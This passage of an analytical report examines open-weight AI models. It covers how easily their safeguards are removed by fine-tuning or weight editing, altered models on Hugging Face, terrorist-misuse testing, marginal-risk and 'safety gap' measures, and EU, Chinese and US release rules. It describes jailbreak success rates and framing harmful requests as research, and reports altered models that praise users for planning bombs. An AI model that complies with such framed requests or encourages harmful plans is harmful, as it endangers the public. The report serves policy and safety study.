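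O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still did poorly on questions about those subjects. The researchers report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that disrupts a model's internal response to harmful text.

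The researchers admit that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to obtain. The fairly harmless biology dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would need scarcer expertise.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use dangerous information that someone supplies. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The team also tried training models on false information about the subject, rather than only removing true information. This often raised their scores on the biology questions, perhaps because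 the false documents still made them familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and conclude that its effects seem to last when developers remove a whole scientific field but not when they remove a niche topic. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that pass the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' models are a limited test of this, because they were trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 3 and were not competitive with other models of their size. A larger and better-trained model might work out more of what was removed.

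The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried removing data from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. In October 2026 it cut cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's gain.

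Moonshot may not have filtered hacking material out of the pretraining data. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material from that later stage, and whatever the base model knew about hacking is still in the weights.

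The small effect also suggests that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Both involve understanding how software fails, and defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. A rare laboratory technique is easier to filter out because few documents describe it and few users will miss it.

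### Why values are harder to protect than knowledge

Text that shapes a model's values is even harder to pick out of training data than text that teaches hacking. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, certain prompts sometimes provoked bad behaviour more easily in the filtered models than in unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models themselves and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

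The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. A model can't describe a laboratory procedure correctly without particular facts, which come from a small share of its training documents. It needs no such facts to be rude, to attempt a harmful request, or to follow "a particular set of principles". They present this as speculation, but it fits the evidence on small datasets. Training on 300 million tokens of scientific papers did not restore the missing biology knowledge, whereas training on the 80 PALMS answers shifted GPT-3's values part of the way.

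Values also appear throughout ordinary text. To remove a cruel persona, a developer would have to remove crime novels, war memoirs, court reports and much of the Bible from the training data. An ideology appears in its supporters' speeches, history textbooks, newspaper reports and the arguments of its opponents, who usually have to explain it. A model trained without any of this would teach history poorly. It would probably also be bad at recognising propaganda or cruelty, which may be why the models trained without toxic text were sometimes less safe.

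Partial filtering would achieve little if models choose between personas as the persona account suggests. Suppose a developer removed 99% of the text that expresses an ideology, and the odds of the matching persona fell a hundredfold as a result. In the toy calculation of persona odds, someone retraining the model with examples that each doubled those odds would need only seven more examples to make up the difference, or 49 more if each example raised the odds by a tenth. Filtering would prevent this retraining completely only if it removed every trace of the ideology.

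Training against simulated tampering has a different problem when used to protect values, because the defender needs a sample of the kind of data the attacker will use. Li and colleagues' definition assumes that both sides draw their data from the same forbidden subject, which is reasonable for virology. But answers about country music can shift a model's politics, and harmless biographical facts can give it a dictator's persona. To prevent such changes, a defender would have to make the model resist learning about nearly everything, and then nobody could adapt it.

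A defender could instead try to protect the outcome. In the formula for TAR, H could measure how far a model's answers on ordinary topics had moved from its original values, and the simulated attacks could use a wide variety of small datasets. This is mathematically possible, but it would require a reliable measure of values, and questionnaires and judge models both have known faults. TAR also did much worse at protecting refusals than knowledge, which is discouraging because refusals are simpler and better defined than a whole outlook.

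None of these defence studies tested value replacement. Tamirisa and colleagues tested dangerous knowledge and refusals, Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, and the studies of filtering and of slowing a model's learning tested knowledge. A fair test would train a defended and an undefended copy of the same model on the same small dataset meant to change their values, then compare their advice on subjects not covered in the dataset.

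The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which values installed by heavy reinforcement learning, or from the start of pretraining, partly survived later training. Instilling values early and thoroughly may therefore work better than trying to keep bad ones out, but in neither experiment did anyone try to replace those values and keep training until they succeeded.

A successful defence would also block people with good reasons to change a model's values. If DeepSeek-R1 had resisted retraining, Perplexity could not have removed its political censorship. Blocking a particular body of knowledge causes the same problem for some biologists, who have good uses for what the filter removed. But far fewer people need to teach a model virology than want to change how it talks about politics, religion or family life.

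## Modified models in circulation and the added risk of a release

No known defence reliably stops people from retraining an open-weight model, and thousands of altered copies are already public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

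These counts rely on tags that uploaders choose, so they miss altered models that nobody has labelled. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to find some of these by mapping which models descend from which others and which datasets their makers used. One unlabelled model, for example, came from a base model without safeguards and three datasets whose makers had deliberately removed the alignment content. A neural network uses a small set of models and datasets already known to be censored or uncensored to estimate the status of the rest.

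Tag counts can also be too high, because people often upload one altered model in several file formats and each upload counts separately. A tagged model may still refuse some harmful requests. One uploader reports that an altered model refuses 7.5% of them. The number of models is also a poor measure of the number of users, since a few popular models could account for most of the use.

Most experiments on removing refusals used small models, but people have altered much larger ones. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and says that other large models have lost their safeguards within days of release. Few people own the hardware to run a model of that size, but someone who does could offer an altered one as an online service from a country with permissive laws, so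 that people without the hardware could use it.

### What the host allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them, so for most altered models it is unclear whether the policy applies.

Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that other models with similar marketing were still available, including some from the same uploader. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about the difference in treatment. It says it also considers milder measures for models that users flag as high risk: making them less visible, asking the owner to make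 them private, or requiring users to meet conditions before downloading.

The code-sharing site GitHub has a rule that comes closer to covering values. GitHub bars projects that use language models for violent extremist propaganda, and it judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. The rule would probably cover a model advertised as a recruiter for a terrorist group, but it would be much harder to apply to a model with the same opinions and a bland description.

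Removing altered models from a popular site would not stop a determined criminal, who could make their own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that making such a model still differs from having it available to everyone. Automated tools have narrowed that difference by greatly reducing the expertise needed to alter a model. The developer of one such tool told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent.

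### Who uses them

Nobody knows much about how people use altered models, because the models run on private computers where their developers can't see the conversations. NPR collected a few anecdotes. Several people on the social network X said they had used altered models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended a refusal-removing tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy a particular building. These anecdotes suggest that people with harmful aims know about altered models, but they don't show how often those people use them or whether the answers are useful.

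There are also ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to study attacks to stop them, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Closed models sometimes hinder this work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol blocked a development team's request for a security scan of its software. It also reports that Hugging Face, after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because closed models had failed to help defend it. This is a good argument for open weights, but a weaker one for removing refusals.

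### Terrorist misuse

The best data on altered models and terrorism come from a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, which its executive director, Adam Hadley, reports in the CTC Sentinel article. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to prompts covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each model received each prompt once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. Two of the models, publicly available versions with their safety training removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

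Across the whole sample, models with their safeguards in place fully refused in only 57% of answers, and about a third of answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. In 15% of answers, some of them included in that third, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the prompt gave research as the reason instead of a wish to cause harm, although the technical content was the same.

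Someone planning an attack can therefore get a good deal of help from an ordinary model by lying about the purpose, which reduces the advantage of an altered one. The compliance rates of the two stripped models don't measure how useful their answers were. An altered model can also run on a private computer with no account, no record of the conversation and no company that can report it, which may matter more to a terrorist than the model's greater compliance.

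Hadley develops this point in reply to an earlier article in the same journal by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin. They argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees, but thinks an altered open-weight model fits that description almost perfectly. The prediction is reasonable, but little direct evidence supports it yet. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers all kinds of AI tools and doesn't show how many of the plotters used an altered model.

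### Models given an ideology

All these figures concern models that lack refusals. Documented cases of someone giving a public model an ideology are much rarer. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) discusses the closest case, a model that a developer trained on posts from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of racist and extremist content. The developer shared it on Hugging Face in 2022, and the site eventually disabled access to it. The example is imperfect because many people on a forum argue with each other, and a model that imitates all of them has a recognisable tone but no consistent doctrine.

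Grok's praise of Hitler apparently came from its system prompt and not from retraining, and Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 openly, to remove censorship.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that altered values are rare. Researchers find models without refusals by searching for the tags, then send harmful requests to confirm that the refusals are gone. Neither method would find a model that answers normally but favours one party when someone asks for advice, and its maker would have no reason to label it. The approach in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* might be adapted to trace models back to openly partisan datasets, but it would not help with datasets that don't look partisan, such as one about country music.

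There may also be less demand for such models, since their makers have to find other people to use them.

Some models that have lost their refusals also seem to have changed in character. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some altered models have a bubbly persona that praises the user for wanting to build a bomb. Hunter worries more about this encouragement than about the information, especially for someone with no other company. But a model that encourages every plan is being agreeable, not promoting a cause of its own, and would presumably be just as enthusiastic about a harmless plan.

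### Marginal risk

How much should a developer worry about adding one more model to all this? The usual answer is to estimate the marginal risk of the release, which compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not.

The second term includes everything people could do anyway with search engines, closed models and the open models already in circulation. A release that greatly helps attackers could therefore still have a low marginal risk if a similar model is already public. The marginal risk can even be negative if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

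Tech Against Terrorism's pilot used one version of this comparison. An AI agent ran the web searches that a competent person might try for each prompt, and graders compared the results with the model's answer. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. This is evidence against the common objection that everything a model knows is already on the internet. But if 15 models can already do this, another may add little, so the comparison with a search engine cannot establish how much risk a new release adds.

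### The safety gap

An open-weight developer also has to decide which version of the model to test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, argue that tests of the version with its safeguards are misleading, because anyone can remove them. They measure what they call effective dangerous capability, which combines what the model knows with how willing it is to help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

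Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about subjects related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous in themselves. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, so a refusal doesn't lower the score. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model without its safeguards and the model with them.

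Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance rate from 5% to 95%.

| | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Without safeguards | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

The model's knowledge is unchanged, but its measured dangerousness rose from 0.035 to 0.665, which is 19 times its earlier value. The safety gap, the difference between the two scores, is 0.63.

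The numbers in this paragraph are invented but close to the real ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or, for all but the largest model, by editing the weights directly. In biology, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

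The safety gap therefore grew with size. Nearly all the models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards in place, so someone who tested only the official versions would have seen no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest. The researchers found the same pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family.

The measure probably understates the growth. A model with no relevant knowledge would still get 25% of the questions right by guessing. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the smallest Llama model scores 0.40 and the largest scores 0.80. On this scale the largest model has twice the relevant knowledge of the smallest, although its raw accuracy is only about one and a half times as high.

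Other problems could make the measure too high. It relies on the assumption that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones, which may not be true. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less, and editing the weights reduced accuracy very little.

A more basic limitation is that the safety gap measures how much the safeguards lower a model's score, not how dangerous the model is. A base model with no safeguards would have a gap of zero, however dangerous it was. The gap also doesn't measure the added risk of a release. If a public model already scores 0.66 without its safeguards, releasing another that scores 0.665 adds almost no risk, even if its safety gap is 0.63. For a decision about release, the most useful number is the model's score without safeguards, compared with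 the same score for the best models already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, an absolute threshold in its own risk framework. To assess marginal risk, it also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

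Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a simulated coding environment. OpenAI kept the resulting models private.

Neither model reached the High threshold, and neither did o3, which outperformed them. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them. An internal safety group reviewed the tests, and the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

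Testing a model after trying to remove its safeguards is a far better basis for a release decision than testing only the official version. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such an attempt on its own model, but OpenAI's study seems to be an example. The test was also demanding because it used OpenAI's own training systems, which few attackers could match in 2025.

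The study still has limits as a measure of marginal risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its second question covered only biology. The answer also applied only to August 2025, since an attacker in 2027 can apply better training methods to the same weights. The comparison with other open models also makes each developer's decision depend on its competitors, because the test becomes easier to pass as they release more capable models.

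### Whether small additions accumulate

If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, the best open model will be about twice as dangerous after 15 releases as it was at the start. Each developer could still truthfully say that its own release added little. Tests that compare each model only with its latest predecessor would miss this cumulative increase.

Open models have been gaining on closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability in June 2026 was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released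 four months earlier.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, has become the main test of whether this matters. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5% on a standard test of that skill, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls.

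*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. The paper concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but that it can also help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

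Lambert (2026) takes a calmer view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, having seen little public evidence of change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has similar abilities, had leaked in April. He expected attacks to increase, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break. One of his reasons is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but a real attacker would still have to get victims to the site.

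A wave of critical security flaws followed in October 2026. Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" had been a poor word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. If a similar model would have been public within a few months anyway, the marginal harm of a release is roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the number of months it came early. Defenders can also use the months before a release. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A delay of a few months was therefore useful, even if nobody could have prevented the eventual spread.

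Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it, while attackers already have open models that they can strip of safeguards and retrain. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years without transforming crime. This is useful evidence against the more dramatic predictions, but it comes from a period when models were much weaker. An article in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and arguing that governments should concentrate on securing their systems.

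Each side seems to be right about a different decision. A single developer can control only its own release, and holding back achieves little if equivalent models are already public. Governments, or developers acting together, can affect the whole series of releases, so they should care about the total added risk. They could compare each new model with both the current best open model and the best one from two years earlier, which would at least show the accumulated change.

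### Propaganda, manipulation and companions

The marginal-risk test suits dangerous knowledge because one good source is enough. Someone who wants to make a weapon will use the most capable model available, so what matters is the maximum:

knowledge available to an attacker ≈ max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where each c is the relevant ability of one public model without its safeguards. A new model that doesn't raise the maximum adds little.

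The harm from altered values adds up differently. A propaganda chatbot affects the people who talk to it, and a second one with other users affects more people. As a rough approximation,

total influence ≈ u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ + … + uₙeₙ,

where u is the number of people who use each altered model and e is its average effect on each of them. If 1,000 altered companion chatbots had 500 regular users each, half a million people would be talking to them, although no single chatbot was more capable than any other. A test of maximum ability would show no change after the first.

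Open models that can hold a fluent conversation have been public for years, and small datasets can already change their values. A new release therefore makes propaganda worse only if it leads people to use altered models more, or if those models influence each user more. It might do so by being cheaper to run, better at a language that earlier models handled badly, or more pleasant to talk to. These are commercial selling points, which people are unlikely to list as dangerous capabilities.

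Measuring influence is also harder than measuring knowledge. Biology questions have correct answers, but people disagree about which values are correct and where persuasion becomes manipulation. The effect may also build up over months. Hadley similarly criticizes tests that look for a single decisive piece of information. He argues that a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might still help a lonely and angry person choose a target or overcome hesitation, and that "small nudges compound". His own pilot graded one answer at a time, so it could not detect such a cumulative effect.

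A marginal-risk test for values is still possible in principle. A developer could train the new model and the best existing open models on the same small datasets, then compare how much data each needed, how well the new values lasted, and how far each altered model shifted the opinions of informed volunteers over several weeks. OpenAI's worst-case study did none of this, since it covered only biology and cybersecurity. If the new model were no more persuasive than the existing ones, that would be fairly good evidence that its release would add little risk per user. The number of users would remain uncertain, because it depends on who adopts the model after release and what they build with it.

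## Rules and practices for releasing weights

Four parties could limit the harm an altered model does: the developer who publishes the weights, the platform that hosts copies, whoever modifies a copy, and whoever offers the result to users. But few current rules deal with harmful changes that take only a few hundred examples.

| Who can act | Current rule or practice | What they can do about a change made with a few hundred examples |
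|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | EU duties, strictest for the most capable models; mostly voluntary safety testing elsewhere | Test for it in advance, delay the release or keep the weights private |
| The hosting platform | Its own content policy | Remove or restrict the copies it knows about |
| The person who modifies the model | EU duties, but only for very large modifications | Publish what they changed and the data they used, though no rule requires it |
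| Whoever deploys the model | Rules for AI products; in China, also rules on content | Test the model's answers and stop offering it |

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models individually.

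| Duty | Other models under an open licence | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Required |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

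An open licence therefore doesn't excuse the developer of a very capable model from testing it. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider also cannot avoid the stricter classification by citing safeguards it has added or plans to add. This is sensible for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. But most of the small open models whose values researchers have changed would fall well below the systemic-risk threshold, so their developers would have to provide only a copyright policy and a data summary.

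A developer can also set conditions in its licence. The Commission accepts terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A licence could therefore forbid terrorist recruitment. It must still let anyone alter the model freely, so a developer that forbade changes to the model's values would probably lose its exemptions.

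Licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. So far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

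### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission says they do only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A common approximation for the computing used in training is

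operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on 400,000 tokens, or about 530 examples of the average length in LIMA, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. The threshold is about 12.5 million times higher, and the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

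If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original training used, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Even the lower threshold is about 200,000 times the compute the example needs.

The threshold misses value replacement because it measures how much computing the training used, not what the training taught. Training on ten examples can remove a model's refusals, and training on answers about music can shift its politics. Editing the weights directly requires no training. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because a limit low enough to cover training on 400,000 tokens would also cover nearly every business that trains a model to answer its customers. The Commission set the threshold high to spare such businesses. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the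 threshold and says it may revise its approach as the technology changes.

The test may allow a broader reading. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that whether a change is significant depends on the case, and removing a very capable model's refusals could plausibly change its systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A change to a model's political outlook would be harder to fit into the test, since it changes neither generality nor capabilities and would affect systemic risk only if the model reached a great many people.

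A modifier who does become a provider must document only the modification and summarise only the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the stricter duties and must notify the Commission. The data summary is probably the most useful of these duties for spotting changed values, because it could reveal a dataset of partisan answers, though it would reveal much less if the dataset were about country music.

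The Commission chose the one-third threshold because, it argues, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the systemic risk. One could infer that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and that a developer of a very capable open model should include stripped and retrained versions in its risk assessment. The guidelines don't state this explicitly.

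### Chinese rules and a voluntary framework

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules set no separate threshold for modification. Because they regulate the content a service produces, they could in principle cover a change in values made with a few hundred examples, which the EU's test could not. However, they regulate content by prescribing values, including political ones, which creates the danger of censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe.

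Guidance on modification is mostly voluntary. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is more detailed. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that a developer judge a model by what a well-resourced person could make of it after fine-tuning, and sort it into one of three zones:

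- Green: the developer can release the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or restricts who can have it, and hosting platforms take precautions too.
- Red: the developer suspends or postpones the release.

They also recommend setting the danger level lower for open models than for closed ones. A company can keep some people from using a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, beginners, skilled developers, professional teams and states can all use them.

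The framework covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking, so it is broader than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. But Concordia AI and Z.AI also advise lighter measures for models well below the frontier. Lighter measures suit dangerous knowledge better than propaganda, because an older and smaller model can write propaganda well.

### American policy in late 2026

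American policy on open weights is unsettled. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a plan for testing these models. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the plan covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which their developers would submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government may review one later if its abilities jump. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

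The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy than as safety policy, since testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and urges the government to make safer American ones a national priority. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House nevertheless left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.

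The government has applied export controls to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still help with open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

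Restricting access to advanced chips could slow the training of new models, but would hardly affect small jobs that retrain existing ones. A machine that carried out 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the 400,000-token example in under half an hour, provided it had enough memory.

The companies disagree too. In July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, 25 companies asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later.

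Anthropic did not sign. Amodei opposes a ban but wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In a statement of Anthropic's position, he was particularly concerned about biology, where someone could spread a virus quickly but making a vaccine for everyone takes years.

### The case for open release

The companies' letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software. Shared code now supports most of the internet, though in the 1980s many people believed software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories have commercial reasons to make this comparison. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia, for instance, gains from every extra model that needs chips. But many of the arguments for openness don't depend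 on the signatories' motives.

Research is one reason to release weights. Researchers usually need them to study a network's internal activity or to test how a model behaves after someone edits it. Without open models, Hossain and colleagues could not have run their tampering tests, and the public would have to rely on companies' own claims about how well their safeguards last. Outsiders can also look for biases and compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. However, reproducing the original training also requires the data and the code.

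Open models also let new companies compete without paying for pretraining. Özcan and colleagues suggest what this might be worth by citing estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide. They acknowledge that few studies have measured the effect of open-weight models, so these figures are only analogies. GitHub provides more direct evidence of demand. It counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

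Privacy is a simpler benefit, because a hospital can run an open model on its own computers and never send patients' records to another company. The hospital can also rely on having the model next year, since nobody can remotely disable a copy already on its own machines. By contrast, when the Commerce Department issued its June directive, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it abruptly disabled the two models for customers everywhere.

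Open weights also let people decide a model's values for themselves. A few companies make the leading closed assistants and choose the values for all their users. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the World Values Survey suggests that those choices suit no country especially well. With open weights, a Catholic school, a trade union or the speakers of a minority language can change the model without asking the developer. Few-example methods make this affordable for groups with little money. They also allow a range of outlooks to stay in use if the largest companies adopt similar values or come under pressure from the same government.

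This benefit and harmful value replacement both depend on the ability to change a model's values. A technical barrier to such changes would stop the union as well as the extremist. A legal barrier would require someone to judge which values are acceptable, and a government or company with that job would have much of the power that open weights are supposed to disperse.

Open weights protect diversity only if people use them to make different models, and many people will keep the original values. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, so a few firms could still strongly influence the values of open models. Concordia AI and Z.AI also warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to products built on it, and that a corrected version helps only those who install it. Still, users who dislike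 an open model's values can change them, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, while users of a closed model have to persuade the company or switch to another model.

### Comparing the proposals

The main proposals for reducing harm differ in how much of this benefit they preserve.

| Proposal | Effect on refusal removal | Effect on value replacement | Effect on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing altered versions before release | Measures the likely worst case | Possible, but no accepted test exists | None if the release goes ahead |
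| Staged release | Gives defenders time to prepare | Small | Delays the benefits |
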